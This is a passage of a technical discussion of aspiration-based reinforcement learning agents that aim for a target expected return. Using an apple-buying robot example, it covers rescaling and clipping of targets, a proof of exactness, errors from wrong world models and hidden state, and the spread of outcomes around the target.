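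Decision transformers also tend to miss attainable targets. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that the original design cannot make the actual return match the target. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, ran several variants on simulated control tasks with targets 100 apart and averaged 30 episodes for each target. They found a considerable gap between the target and the actual return, and on HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot learns to run, the return hardly changed with the target. They hypothesize that the networks treat the return-to-go as just another input and don't learn that a higher number should go with better actions. If so, these results provide little evidence about the hard update, because a network that barely responds to its target would miss it under any rule for passing the target on.

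### A target of 10 that ends at 12.5

Dumas shows that the hard update can fail even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. The agent starts in a state $s_i$ with a target of 10 and no discounting. Its first action leads with equal probability to state $s_0$, with a reward of 15, or to state $s_1$, with a reward of 1. The agent receives no further reward in $s_0$. In $s_1$ it can take action $a_0$, which yields 9, or action $a_1$. Suppose $a_1$ yields 0.

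If the agent lands in $s_0$, the hard update gives it a target of $10-15=-5$. It has no way to lose 5, so it finishes with 15. If it lands in $s_1$, its target is $10-1=9$, so it takes $a_0$ and finishes with exactly 10. The expected return is $(15+10)/2=12.5$.

The target of 10 is feasible, since the agent's expected return ranges from $(15+1)/2=8$ if it takes $a_1$ in $s_1$ to 12.5 if it takes $a_0$. But an agent with this target acts exactly like a maximizer and gets 12.5. The exact reward for $a_1$ doesn't matter, provided it is at most 4. With a higher reward, 10 would lie below the feasibility interval and no rule could hit it.

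A target of $-5$ is consistent but not feasible. Replacing it with 0, the nearest feasible target, breaks consistency, because the reward plus the next target is then 15 in one case and 10 in the other. To restore the average, the target in $s_1$ has to fall by 5, from 9 to 4, to offset the increase of 5 in $s_0$. The hard update cannot produce this number because the only reward it uses in $s_1$ is the 1 that the agent received, not the 15 that it might have received instead.

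The apple robot has the same problem. Suppose its target is 2.5 apples and it takes public transport. The journey yields no apples, so the hard update leaves the target at 2.5. If the market is open when the robot arrives, it has to buy at least one pack, and it buys exactly one because 3 is the closest it can get to 2.5. If the market has closed, it gets nothing. Its average is $\tfrac23\cdot3=2$ apples, which is below its target and at the bottom of public transport's interval of $[2,4]$.

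### Aspiration rescaling

Aspiration rescaling avoids both misses by fixing the relative position of the next target before the agent knows where it will land. The agent first computes where its action-aspiration lies in the action's feasibility interval:

$$\lambda=\frac{E(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)}.$$

Whichever state follows, its target is the value at the same relative position in that state's own interval:

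$$E(s')=V_{\min}(s')+\lambda\,\bigl(V_{\max}(s')-V_{\min}(s')\bigr).$$

The new target is feasible because $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. For consistency, suppose each possible next target lies the same fraction of the way up its interval. As that fraction goes from 0 to 1, the average of reward plus discounted target rises linearly from $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ to $Q_{\max}(s,a)$, so at $\lambda$ it equals $E(s,a)$.

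If the robot has a target of 2.5 apples and takes public transport, then $\lambda=(2.5-2)/(4-2)=0.25$. If it reaches the market, where the interval is $[3,6]$, its target becomes $3+0.25\cdot3=3.75$. If it comes home with nothing, the interval is $[0,0]$ and the target is 0. The average of these targets, weighted by probability, is $\tfrac23\cdot3.75+\tfrac13\cdot0=2.5$. At the market, the robot meets its target of 3.75 by buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise.

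The robot's target rises from 2.5 to 3.75, although it has gained and lost nothing on the way, because the 2.5 was an average that included the days on which the market has closed. Once the robot is at the market, that outcome is ruled out, so it has to aim higher to make up for those days. If it had walked, its target would not have changed in this way, since walking always leads to the market and so has the same interval as the market.

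In Dumas's example, the first action has the interval $[8,12.5]$, so a target of 10 gives $\lambda=2/4.5=4/9$.

| Next state | Reward | Feasibility interval | Target after a hard update | Target after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 15 | [0, 0] | −5 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | 1 | [0, 9] | 9 | 4 |

With rescaling, the agent in $s_1$ takes $a_0$ with probability 4/9 and $a_1$ otherwise, so its expected return from $s_1$ is 4. The overall expected return is $\tfrac12\cdot15+\tfrac12\cdot(1+4)=10$.

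Neither example shows that rescaling is better than other correct rules, because in both, one possible next state has only one feasible target. Consistency then determines the target in the other state, so every rule that meets both conditions gives 3.75 at the market and 4 in $s_1$.

Algorithm 1 thus clips the target when passing it from a state to an action and rescales it when passing it from an action to a state. If clipping raises one action's target and lowers another's, the agent can choose the action probabilities so that the average still equals the state's target. The agent cannot choose the probabilities of the next states, so clipping there would leave an uncorrected error, as happened when the agent in $s_0$ replaced $-5$ with 0.

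If the action's interval is a single point, the formula for $\lambda$ gives 0/0, but any value will do because every next state that can occur also has a single feasible target. If clipping has put the action-aspiration at an end of the action's interval, $\lambda$ is 0 or 1 and every later target lies at the same end of its interval, so the agent minimizes or maximizes the expected return for the rest of the episode.

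As with clipping, the ends of the intervals can come from other policies. In Dumas's first version, the upper and lower ends for an action are the expected returns from taking it, then taking the best or worst action in the next state, and then returning to the agent's own policy. Dumas proves that the rule remains consistent for any lower and upper bounds on the agent's own action values in each state, as long as the action's interval uses the same bounds as the next state's interval.

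### Luck

Rescaling doesn't use the reward the agent receives, which Heitzig, Dima and Fischer acknowledge might seem counterintuitive. They explain that the action's interval includes the expected reward from the step and the next state's interval doesn't, so moving from one interval to the other removes the reward implicitly. The agent doesn't have to observe its rewards while it acts, only its state.

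But this update in effect subtracts the expected reward from the target, and the actual reward may be different. Suppose that on half of the robot's walks to the market a neighbour gives it three apples. Walking now has the interval $[4.5,7.5]$. With a target of 6, $\lambda$ is 1/2, and the robot arrives at the market with a target of 4.5 whether or not it met the neighbour. It buys one pack or two with equal probability and brings home 3, 6 or 9 apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With a hard update, the robot arrives with a target of 3 if it got the gift and buys one pack, or with a target of 6 if it didn't and buys two. Either way, it brings home exactly 6 apples.

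So the hard update is better when the agent can still make up for its luck, but in this example it meets both conditions only for a target of 6. With a target of 5, the hard update gives the robot with the gift a new target of 2. The robot still has to buy a pack, so it ends up with 6 apples. Without the gift it averages 5, so the overall average is 5.5. Rescaling gives the robot a target of 3.5 at the market with or without the gift, so its average is $1.5+3.5=5$.

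The two rules differ in effect only when an action's next state or reward is random. If an action always leads to the same state with the same reward, its interval is the next state's interval multiplied by $\gamma$ and shifted by the reward. The hard update subtracts the reward and divides by $\gamma$, which keeps the target's relative position, so it gives the same target as rescaling whenever the old target lies in the action's interval. If the old target lies outside, the hard update gives an infeasible target, and the closest the agent can get is the end of the interval, which is the target rescaling would have given.

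Which rule is better also depends on how the miss is measured. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* aims to minimize the average absolute difference between the target and the return of an individual episode. By this measure the hard update does better in Dumas's example, where its returns of 15 and 10 miss the target by 2.5 on average. The rescaling agent returns 15 half the time, and in the other half it returns 10 with probability 4/9 and 1 with probability 5/9, so its average miss is 5. Its average return equals the target because the low return in $s_1$ offsets the high return in $s_0$, although no single episode visits both.

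An agent with a world model can have some of both advantages. It could subtract the reward and a further amount $c$, the same for every possible next state, then clip the result to the next state's interval, choosing $c$ to make the rule consistent. For the robot with a target of 5 apples, $c$ is 1. Its target at the market is 3 after a gift and 4 otherwise, so it averages 6 apples with a gift and 4 without, compared with 6.5 and 3.5 under rescaling. A suitable $c$ exists whenever the action-aspiration is feasible, because the average return falls continuously from $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ to $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ as $c$ grows.

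This rule takes more computation, because finding $c$ means going through every state the action could have led to, whereas rescaling only needs the ends of two intervals. It also pushes the agent to extremes more often. For example, after a gift, the robot has to buy the smallest amount possible, as a minimizer would. Under rescaling, a target in the interior of the action's interval stays in the interior of the next state's interval, unless that interval is a single point, so random transitions never force the agent to maximize or minimize. If the agent has to estimate the intervals from experience, errors in the estimates carry over directly into its rescaled targets.

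When a task repeats, someone other than the robot can do the subtraction. The household does this with its standing rule of asking for $26-x$ apples when it has $x$ in stock. If the robot brings home three apples too many this week, next week's stock is three higher and the target is three lower. This is a hard update between episodes, except that the 21 apples the household eats each week are added back. The robot can therefore ignore its luck during a trip, and the household corrects for it a week later, provided that the market can meet the corrected target.

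## Why the average comes out exact, and what breaks it

Algorithm 1 sets its targets so that each step has the right average. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the average is also right over a whole episode. In any MDP with finitely many states and no cycles, the expected return of Algorithm 1 equals the starting target $E(s_0)$ if the world model predicts transitions correctly and $E(s_0)$ lies in the starting state's feasibility interval.

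### The proof

The proof first shows that, at every step, each target lies in the feasibility interval of its state or action. The starting target is feasible by assumption, and clipping and rescaling produce only feasible targets, so the agent can always find a bracketing pair.

Write $J(s,e)$ for the expected return that Algorithm 1 really produces from state $s$ when its state-aspiration is $e$. Write $J(s,a,e)$ for the same quantity once the agent has chosen action $a$ with action-aspiration $e$. There are two claims to prove:

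1. $J(s,e)=e$ for every state $s$ and every $e$ in $V(s)$.
2. $J(s,a,e)=e$ for every action $a$ in $s$ and every $e$ in $Q(s,a)$.

The induction runs backward from the end of the episode. In a terminal state the only feasible target is 0 and the return still to come is 0, so claim 1 holds. Now take any other state $s$ and suppose that claim 1 holds in every state that can follow it. If the agent takes $a$ with action-aspiration $e$, then

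$$\begin{aligned}
J(s,a,e)&=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(r(s,a,s')+J(s',E(s'))\bigr)\\
&=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(r(s,a,s')+E(s')\bigr)\\
&=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(r(s,a,s')+(1-\lambda)V_{\min}(s')+\lambda V_{\max}(s')\bigr)\\
&=(1-\lambda)\,Q_{\min}(s,a)+\lambda\,Q_{\max}(s,a)\\
&=e.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the induction hypothesis, and the third uses the rescaling rule. In the fourth, $\lambda$ comes out of the sum because it is the same for every next state, and the remaining sums equal $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ by the Bellman equations. The last line follows from the definition of $\lambda$. This proves claim 2 for every action in $s$.

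Claim 1 for $s$ follows from the choice of the mixing probability $p$:

$$J(s,e)=(1-p)\,J(s,a^-,E(s,a^-))+p\,J(s,a^+,E(s,a^+))=(1-p)\,E(s,a^-)+p\,E(s,a^+)=e.$$

Since the MDP has no cycles, repeating this argument backward through the states eventually reaches $s_0$, where claim 1 is the theorem. An MDP with cycles needs more care, because a robot that can always put off its shopping until tomorrow might keep its target of 2.5 apples every day and never buy any.

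### Any bracketing pair will do

The proof holds for any bracketing pair, so the agent can use a different rule for picking the pair in each state, or let a person choose. The choice can also be random, because every possible pair gives an average of $e$, and so the average over pairs is $e$. Even someone choosing the pairs to make the agent miss its target could not change the average.

The only restriction is that the pair must be chosen before the coin toss. Suppose the target is 2.5 apples and the pair is staying home and walking, so the robot walks with probability 5/6. If somebody switches the pair whenever the coin lands on staying home, so that the robot takes public transport, the average becomes $\tfrac56\cdot3+\tfrac16\cdot2.5\approx2.92$ instead of 2.5.

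The proof also requires the agent to remember its current target. Dima and colleagues formalize this as a policy whose memory holds the target. If a robot starts with a target of 2.5 apples, its target at the market is 3 if it walked there and 3.75 if it took public transport, so it behaves differently in the same state.

### An average over episodes

The theorem is about the average over many episodes. A robot with a target of 2.5 never brings home 2.5 apples, because the market sells them in packs of three. A reader of *Aspiration-based Q-learning* worried that a powerful agent would go to unreasonable lengths to maximize the chance of harvesting exactly $X$ apples. Heitzig replied that the agent aims only for an average of $X$ over many trials.

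He added that an agent facing many different tasks can be expected to meet its goals on average, provided the returns are bounded and the random events in different tasks are independent enough for the law of large numbers to apply. Suppose the robot has a target of 2.5 and always takes public transport. If each trip fails independently with probability 1/3, the robot's average over a year will be close to 2.5. If instead there is a one in three chance of a strike that lasts all year, the robot averages 0 in a strike year and about 3.75 in any other year. The expected return of each trip is still 2.5, so the theorem holds, but the average in any single year is far from the target.

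### A wrong world model

Suppose public transport gets the robot to the market half the time, but its world model puts the probability at 2/3. With a target of 2.5, the robot still aims for 3.75 apples if it reaches the market. It gets there on only half of its trips, so it averages $\tfrac12\cdot3.75=1.875$ apples. A robot that mixes staying home and walking still averages exactly 2.5, because it never uses the wrong probability. So when the model is wrong, the average depends on which pair of actions the robot mixes.

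The intervals are wrong too. With the correct probability, public transport has the interval $[1.5,3]$. A robot with a target of 3.5 may take public transport because its model wrongly treats 3.5 as feasible, but even buying two packs every time would only give 3 on average.

Algorithm 1 doesn't correct the error. The robot sees that it came home empty-handed, but its later targets come from the model's intervals, and it starts the next trip with the same model. If the household asks for 2.5 apples every week, it will be 32.5 apples short after a year. If it instead follows its standing rule of asking for 26 apples minus the current stock, the gap stays at 0.625 apples, because next week's order includes last week's shortfall.

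Errors in the other direction also matter. If public transport always gets through, the robot averages 3.75 apples, 1.25 more than its target. A maximizer would lose nothing from this error because it walks anyway.

### How large the miss can be

Let $\hat P$ be the probabilities in the world model and $P$ the real ones. The agent chooses its targets so that they are consistent under the model, which means that $e=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,(r(s,a,s')+E(s'))$. Subtracting this from the first line of the proof gives

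$$J(s,a,e)-e=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(J(s',E(s'))-E(s')\bigr)+\sum_{s'}\bigl(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)\bigl(r(s,a,s')+E(s')\bigr).$$

The sum on the left is the average miss from the next state on, and the sum on the right is what the current step contributes. Mixing adds nothing to the miss, because the agent knows the probabilities it mixes with. Applying the equation at every step shows that the total miss is the sum of the right-hand terms, averaged over real episodes.

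The total variation distance between $P$ and $\hat P$, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, is the amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, the worst case moves $\varepsilon$ of probability from the best next state to the worst one. Let $D$ be the largest possible gap between two next states in reward plus next target, and let $N$ be the number of steps. Then

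$$|J(s_0,E(s_0))-E(s_0)|\le \varepsilon\cdot N\cdot D.$$

For the robot on public transport, $\varepsilon=\tfrac23-\tfrac12=\tfrac16$. The next target is 3.75 at the market and 0 otherwise, so $D=3.75$. The model's probability is wrong at only one step, so the bound is $\tfrac16\cdot3.75=0.625$, which is exactly the gap between 2.5 and 1.875. Counting the purchase at the market as a second step would double the bound unnecessarily, since the model is correct there.

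This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an inaccurate model. In *CSE 542*, a course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson writes the error in a policy's value as the one-step mismatch $(P-\hat P)V$, accumulated over the states the policy visits. That version uses visits under the model and the real values, while the equation above uses real visits and the model's values. The equation above suits a planning agent because the agent knows its own targets, so it can calculate $D$ before it acts.

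The bound is loose for long episodes. Suppose a stall hands out one apple a day for 100 days and the model treats this as certain, but each night there is a 1 percent chance that the stall closes for good. The agent has a target of 100 apples. There are 99 nights, and a closure loses at most 99 apples, so the bound $\varepsilon ND$ is about 98, almost as large as the target. A later closure loses fewer apples, and accounting for this lowers the bound to $0.01\cdot(99+98+\dots+1)=49.5$. The agent actually averages 63.4 apples, which is 36.6 below the target.

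The figure of 49.5 is still too high because it includes the loss from closing a stall that may already be closed. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the looseness of the usual bound to the same double counting. The standard proof adds newly misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap after each step. Their bound is for discounted returns over an infinite horizon, and their example showing that it can't be improved works much like the stall.

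*Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, by Mastin and Jaillet, studies a maximizer that plans with wrong probabilities in episodes of fixed length. With rewards between 0 and $\bar R$ and $T$ stages, it does worse than the best policy by at most $\varepsilon\bar R\,T(T+1)$. Half of this bound comes from the gap between the policy's predicted value and its actual value, and the other half from the gap between the predicted value and the best possible one. Only the first half matters to an agent with a target, since it doesn't need to match the best policy. But that half also grows with the square of the episode's length, so a model that is good enough for a ten-step task may be useless for a thousand-step one.

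### Making the agent less sensitive

The designer has some control over $D$. Staying home always leads to the same outcome, so its spread is 0 and it contributes no error. Public transport has a spread of 3.75. With $\beta=10$, the rule that favours actions close to the target makes the robot take public transport nearly always, and the robot misses by about 0.58 apples. Drawing the pair uniformly reduces the miss to about 0.47. A designer who doubts some of the model's probabilities could add the spread to the score that the agent uses to pick its pair.

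The rule for passing on the target matters too. The hard update subtracts the reward from the target, so the reward plus the next target is always the same, and the spread is 0 as long as the new targets stay feasible. Suppose the robot expects the neighbour to give it three apples on half of its walks to the market, but the gifts come on only a quarter of them. If the robot rescales a target of 6, it still aims for 4.5 at the market and averages $0.75+4.5=5.25$ apples. With the hard update, it still gets exactly 6 on every trip.

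Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could also use its free choice of actions to improve its model, by favouring actions it expects to be informative. After 100 trips by public transport, the robot's estimate of the success rate would have a standard error of about 0.047, or about 0.18 apples at a market target of 3.75. It would have to make those trips with the inaccurate model, though, so it would be less accurate at first.

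### Rewards that are right only on average

The proof uses rewards only inside averages, so Heitzig, Dima and Fischer require the model to give only the expected reward for each combination of state, action and next state. If a pack contains two to four apples, with an average of three, the theorem still holds, although the return varies more.

If the averages are wrong, the errors add up over the steps, so an error of at most $\eta$ per step moves the expected return by at most $\eta N$. Suppose the packs hold 2.8 apples on average instead of 3. A robot with a target of 2.5 buys $2.5/3=5/6$ of a pack per day on average, so it brings home about 2.33 apples. The result is the same whether the robot takes public transport or mixes walking with staying home, because every apple comes from a pack and the average number of packs is the same.

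The model must also include every way the episode can end. In the household example, the trip ends when the robot returns, when a family member calls it on its phone, or when its battery runs out. A model that omits the battery is wrong about some transitions, so the error bound applies to it as to any other wrong model.

### Targets out of reach

No method can meet a request for 7 apples. The agent can detect this before leaving home by checking whether the target lies in the interval $[0,6]$, and it could then report the problem instead of acting.

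The alternative is to clip the starting target to the nearest feasible value. Dumas builds a similar fallback into the learning agents, which take the lowest-valued action if every estimated value is above the target and the highest-valued action if every one is below. In the household example, clipping turns a request for 7 apples into a target of 6 and makes the robot a maximizer, so a mistaken request is enough to produce the behaviour the method is meant to avoid.

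Milder reference policies limit the damage. Suppose the upper reference policy walks to the market and buys one or two packs with equal probability, which yields 4.5 apples on average. A request for 7 is then lowered to a target of 4.5, and the robot keeps mixing one and two packs at the market. However, it can no longer meet requests between 4.5 and 6, which the market could supply.

If the model is correct, only the starting target can be infeasible, because the invariant keeps every later target feasible. With a wrong model, the later targets are still feasible according to the model, so the agent doesn't get stuck or detect a problem, but its expected return misses the starting target.

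### Hidden state

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the MDP. The agent doesn't need to see a hidden cause that affects only one step, because the transition probabilities already include its effect. For example, the robot needs to know that transport fails a third of the time, but it doesn't need to know why.

A hidden cause that affects several steps can break the guarantee. Suppose half of all days are busy. On quiet days public transport always gets through and the market sells any number of packs. On busy days transport gets through only a third of the time, and the market limits each customer to one pack. The overall success rate of transport is still $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac23$. But the probability that the day is quiet now depends on how the robot reached the market. It is 1/2 if the robot walked and 3/4 if it came by transport, so asking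 for two packs yields 4.5 apples on average in the first case and 5.25 in the second.

A model with a single market state can store only one expected number of apples for this action. If the robot learned that number from past visits, two thirds of which it reached by transport, the number is 5. With a target of 4, the robot walks to the market and then asks for two packs half the time. It averages $\tfrac12\cdot3+\tfrac12\cdot4.5=3.75$ apples, which is below the target.

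The robot can fix this without finding out whether the day is busy, by treating "at the market on foot" and "at the market by transport" as two states. Walking then has the interval $[3,4.5]$, the robot asks for two packs with probability 2/3, and the average is exactly 4. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer allow such distinctions by letting the world model build the state from all the observations so far. They list partially observed MDPs, in which the agent sees only signals of the true state, as a later generalization.

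In an episode of limited length with finitely many possible observations, the agent could use the whole history as its state. The resulting MDP is finite and has no cycles, so the theorem applies, but the MDP's size is a problem. Lobel and Parr mention the common workaround of grouping similar beliefs about the hidden state and treating each group as one state. This makes the model inexact, so the error bound applies.

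### The cost of planning

The two planning sweeps take time proportional to the number of possible transitions, and the robot's day has only six. The intervals don't depend on the target, so the household can order a different number of apples each week without new planning, as long as the market and the transport stay the same. Dima and colleagues point out that the work per step during the episode doesn't depend on the number of states.

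A linear-time algorithm is fast only if the number of transitions is manageable. Dima and colleagues use two test environments with ten time steps that show how much this number can vary. One is a five-by-five grid on which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. Since different paths lead to the same squares, there are at most $25\cdot10\cdot5=1{,}250$ transitions. The other is a tree with two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action. No two paths in it meet, so it has about 1.4 million transitions. If some hidden feature forced the agent on the grid to remember its whole sequence of moves, the grid would also become a tree, with about 12 million transitions.

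Hitting targets for several quantities at once, such as apples, pears and money, takes more computation. With $d$ quantities, the agent needs $d+1$ reference policies whose values surround the target. Dima and colleagues search for these policies one at a time, and each candidate requires another backward pass through the model. In 1,000 random trees for each $d$ from 1 to 8, the search needed fewer than $2d+1$ candidates on average. They have no proof that this holds in general, but they conjecture that the number also grows in proportion to $d$ in other well-behaved environments.

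## The spread of outcomes around an exact average

Algorithm 1 reaches its target expected return with any bracketing pair, and so does a single coin toss between the maximizing and minimizing policies. But how much the number of apples varies from day to day depends on the method. The table shows three ways for the apple robot to average exactly 2.5 apples. The variance is the average squared distance between the return and 2.5.

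| How the robot reaches 2.5 | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes staying home and walking | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Takes public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4.25 |
| Tosses a coin between maximizing and minimizing | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 8.75 |

The robot can only come home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, so for a fixed average, the probability $q$ of six apples determines the other two probabilities. For an average of 2.5, the probability of three apples is $\tfrac56-2q$ and the probability of none is $\tfrac16+q$, so each extra day with six apples comes with an extra day with none. The variance is $1.25+18q$. Since $q$ can range from 0 to 5/12, the mix of staying home and walking has the smallest variance of any policy with this average, and the coin toss has the largest. The uniformly random policy is between the two, with $q=5/18$ and a variance of 6.25.

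Over many trips, the difference in spread between the methods shrinks relative to the total. If the household asks for 2.5 apples every week and the trips are independent, it gets 130 apples a year on average with each method. The standard deviation of the yearly total is about 8 apples if the robot mixes staying home and walking, 15 if it takes public transport, and 21 if it tosses the coin. On a single trip, a robot that tosses the coin is more likely than not to come home with nothing.

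### A single climate

The spread matters most when a task happens only once. Buying too many apples this week can make up for buying too few last week, but a climate error can't be offset this way. In the climate example of Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, the agent causes either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 14 °C and that the agent could cool the planet to 4 °C or heat it to 74 °C. Then $\lambda=(14-4)/(74-4)=1/7$, so the agent causes an ice age with probability 6/7 and the greenhouse effect with probability 1/7. The expected temperature is exactly 14 °C, but the standard deviation is about 24 °C, and the planet always ends up either 10 °C too cold or 60 °C too hot.

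The coin-tossing agent meets the standard of the exactness theorem. Algorithm 1 has the same guarantee but is less extreme. When it takes an action whose feasibility interval lies below the target, clipping makes it maximize from then on, which brings the return back up towards the target. The coin-tossing agent keeps minimizing if the coin lands on the low side.

A small variance would rule out the ice age, but it would constrain only the targeted quantity. An agent could still hold the temperature at 14 °C with certainty by a method that ruins the harvest. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer acknowledge that even the household in their example would want a small variance, and they treat this as a performance criterion to add to the target.

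### Calculating the variance in advance

Dima and colleagues give a recursion that the agent can use to calculate the variance before it acts. It works with the second moment, the average of the squared return. If an action yields the reward $r$ and the rest of the episode yields $G$, the squared return is $(r+G)^2=r^2+2rG+G^2$. Write $M(s,a,e)$ for the second moment after the agent takes $a$ in $s$ with action-aspiration $e$. For a single quantity,

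$$M(s,a,e)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(r^2+2r\,E(s')+M(s',E(s'))\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(s,a,e)=M(s,a,e)-e^2.$$

Here $r$ is short for $r(s,a,s')$, and $M(s',E(s'))$ is the average of the second moments of the next actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them. $M$ is 0 in terminal states. The general formula uses the expected return from $s'$ instead of the target $E(s')$, but the two are equal by the exactness theorem.

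If the robot takes public transport with a target of 2.5, its target at the market is 3.75. It buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4, so the second moment there is $\tfrac34\cdot9+\tfrac14\cdot36=15.75$. The journey succeeds with probability 2/3 and yields no apples itself, so the second moment at home is $\tfrac23\cdot15.75=10.5$, and the variance is $10.5-2.5^2=4.25$.

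The middle term, $2r\,E(s')$, reflects how well the next target compensates for luck. With the neighbour's gifts and a target of 6, a robot that got a gift aims for 4.5 apples at the market under rescaling and for 3 under the hard update. The middle term therefore contributes 13.5 to the second moment under rescaling and 9 under the hard update. The other terms are the same for both rules, so the second moments are 40.5 and 36. Subtracting $6^2=36$ leaves a variance of 4.5 for rescaling and 0 for the hard update.

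Algorithm 1 can hit the average exactly using expected rewards from the world model, but the recursion for the variance also requires expected squared rewards, which Heitzig, Dima and Fischer mention as a function they might have to add. If a pack holds two, three or four apples with equal probability, its average is still 3, but its average square is $29/3\approx9.67$ instead of 9. A robot that always buys one pack then has a variance of about 0.67 instead of 0.

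### Choosing actions by their variance

Dima and colleagues distinguish between myopic criteria, which use only numbers that the agent already has at the current step, and farsighted criteria, which take its later behaviour into account. Their myopic way to reduce variance is to prefer action-aspirations close to the state-aspiration. In the robot example, this increases variance instead. With a target of 2.5, public transport matches the target exactly, but its variance is more than three times that of mixing staying home and walking.

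The closeness criterion measures only the spread added by choosing between actions, so it misses the spread that public transport adds later. Picking the actions with the lowest variance instead ignores the spread added by the choice. Staying home and walking to buy one pack both have a variance of 0, so a robot following this rule would toss a coin between them. Suppose a delivery service also brings two or three apples with equal probability. Its variance is 0.25 without a coin toss, compared with 1.25 for the mix, but the closeness criterion ranks it second to last.

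To include both kinds of spread, the agent has to evaluate the pair as a whole. The variance of a bracketing pair is

$$(1-p)\,M(s,a^-,E(s,a^-))+p\,M(s,a^+,E(s,a^+))-E(s)^2.$$

For staying home and walking, the variance is $\tfrac56\cdot9-6.25=1.25$. Scoring each action separately by its average squared distance from 2.5 does not work either. Staying home scores 6.25 and public transport 4.25, so the robot would pick public transport as its lower action and take it every time. To find the pair with the lowest variance, an agent must therefore compare actions with each other, which Heitzig, Dima and Fischer wanted to avoid because of the computing time.

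The recursion also requires the continuation policy, the rule the agent will follow after the current step. Suppose the household tells the robot in the evening that its target for the next day will be 2.5. The robot's average will be 2.5 whichever pair it picks in the morning, so it can plan for the average without choosing a pair yet. But the second moment will be 7.5 if it mixes staying home and walking, and 10.5 if it takes public transport. If it draws the pair uniformly at random, the second moment is $\tfrac14\cdot7.5+\tfrac34\cdot10.5=9.75$ and the variance is 3.5. The robot can't compare the variances of its options in the evening until it has decided how it will choose in the morning.

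Dima and colleagues' action-selection algorithm draws a few candidate actions and then draws one of those, so it never calculates the probability of each action. They say it can easily be changed to calculate these probabilities, and they give that version in a supplement.

The amount of computation is a bigger problem in long tasks. A state has one feasibility interval, but it needs a separate second moment for every target the agent might have on arrival. The robot's market already has two, one for a target of 3 after walking and one for 3.75 after public transport. In a long episode the number of targets can grow with the number of paths, so a single sweep through the states is no longer enough. The agent could round the targets to a grid and calculate an approximate variance. Errors in this estimate could make it pick a worse pair but would not affect its average, which is exact for any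 pair.

### Would a capable agent strain to hit the number?

A reader of *Aspiration-based Q-learning* worried that an agent would make unreasonable efforts to harvest exactly $X$ apples, and that these efforts would have side effects. The reader thought an expected-return target only postpones the problem of maximization. Heitzig replied that the agent aims for an average of $X$, not for the highest probability of exactly $X$.

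Suppose a robot is meant to bring home three apples, but on one trip in a hundred it loses everything it bought. If it maximizes the probability of bringing home exactly three apples, it has a reason to guard its bag and then to bring a second robot along, since each further precaution raises that probability slightly. If it instead has an expected-return target of 3, it can accept the risk and buy a second pack of three apples about once in a hundred trips. Its average is then exactly 3, and more precautions would bring it no closer to its goal.

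But the reader was right that a target for the average doesn't keep an agent from taking extreme actions. The climate agent's target doesn't depend on the probability of 14 °C either, and the agent still causes an ice age. The reply shows only that the target gives the agent no reason to pursue certainty.

Reducing the spread can also bring the strain back. When the average is fixed at the target, minimizing the variance is the same as minimizing the average squared distance from the target. The robot that sometimes loses its apples has a variance of 0.18, because it brings home nothing on one percent of trips and six apples on another one percent. If it had to minimize its variance, it would have a reason to guard its bag. SatisfIA's advice to favour low scores without strictly minimizing them therefore also applies to the variance.

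After Heitzig's reply, the reader suggested, as another safeguard, that people or other programs could examine the learned policy before anyone uses it, since it no longer changes. Heitzig agreed for policies and environments simple enough to understand, and proposed that in harder cases another AI could try to prove the policy unsafe. An examiner would notice the ice age by looking at the distribution of outcomes, but not by checking only the average.

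### Targeting the whole distribution

A designer could instead make limits on the spread part of the goal. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer sketch a more demanding version of the shopping task, in which the household's stock must average 26 apples with a standard deviation of at most 3. The 5 percent quantile, the level that outcomes fall below in only one case in twenty, must also be at least 10 for the apples and at least 8 billion for the number of surviving humans.

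Some conditions on the spread can be written as averages. The probability of bringing home no apples is the average of a second quantity that is 1 on days when that happens and 0 otherwise, so the household could ask for an average of 2.5 apples and a probability of 0.2 of getting none. The robot then has to bring home six apples with probability 1/30, and the variance of the number of apples is 1.85. Dima and colleagues designed their method for several quantities, including probabilities of events, so such goals can keep an exact guarantee. The squared return is harder to handle because what a step adds to it depends on the reward so far. An agent that has collected $R$ and receives $r$ adds $2Rr+r^2$, so the state would have to include $R$.

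*Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz, 2025) allows any goal that depends on the joint distribution of the final state and the accumulated reward, subject to a continuity condition. The goal can be the average return, the probability of reaching a threshold or the distance to a given distribution. The method treats the whole joint distribution as the state of a new, "lifted" decision process. The current distribution and the agent's decision rule determine the next distribution, so the new process is deterministic and backward recursion finds the best rules.

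Bäuerle and colleagues prove that the agent can base its actions on only the current step, the current state and the reward so far, though it may have to randomize. In the gift example, a robot that ignores the reward so far must behave the same way at the market with or without the neighbour's apples, so it can't bring home exactly six apples every time. Memory makes new distributions reachable, but not new averages. However, even an MDP with finitely many states has infinitely many possible distributions, so the recursion is hard to compute.

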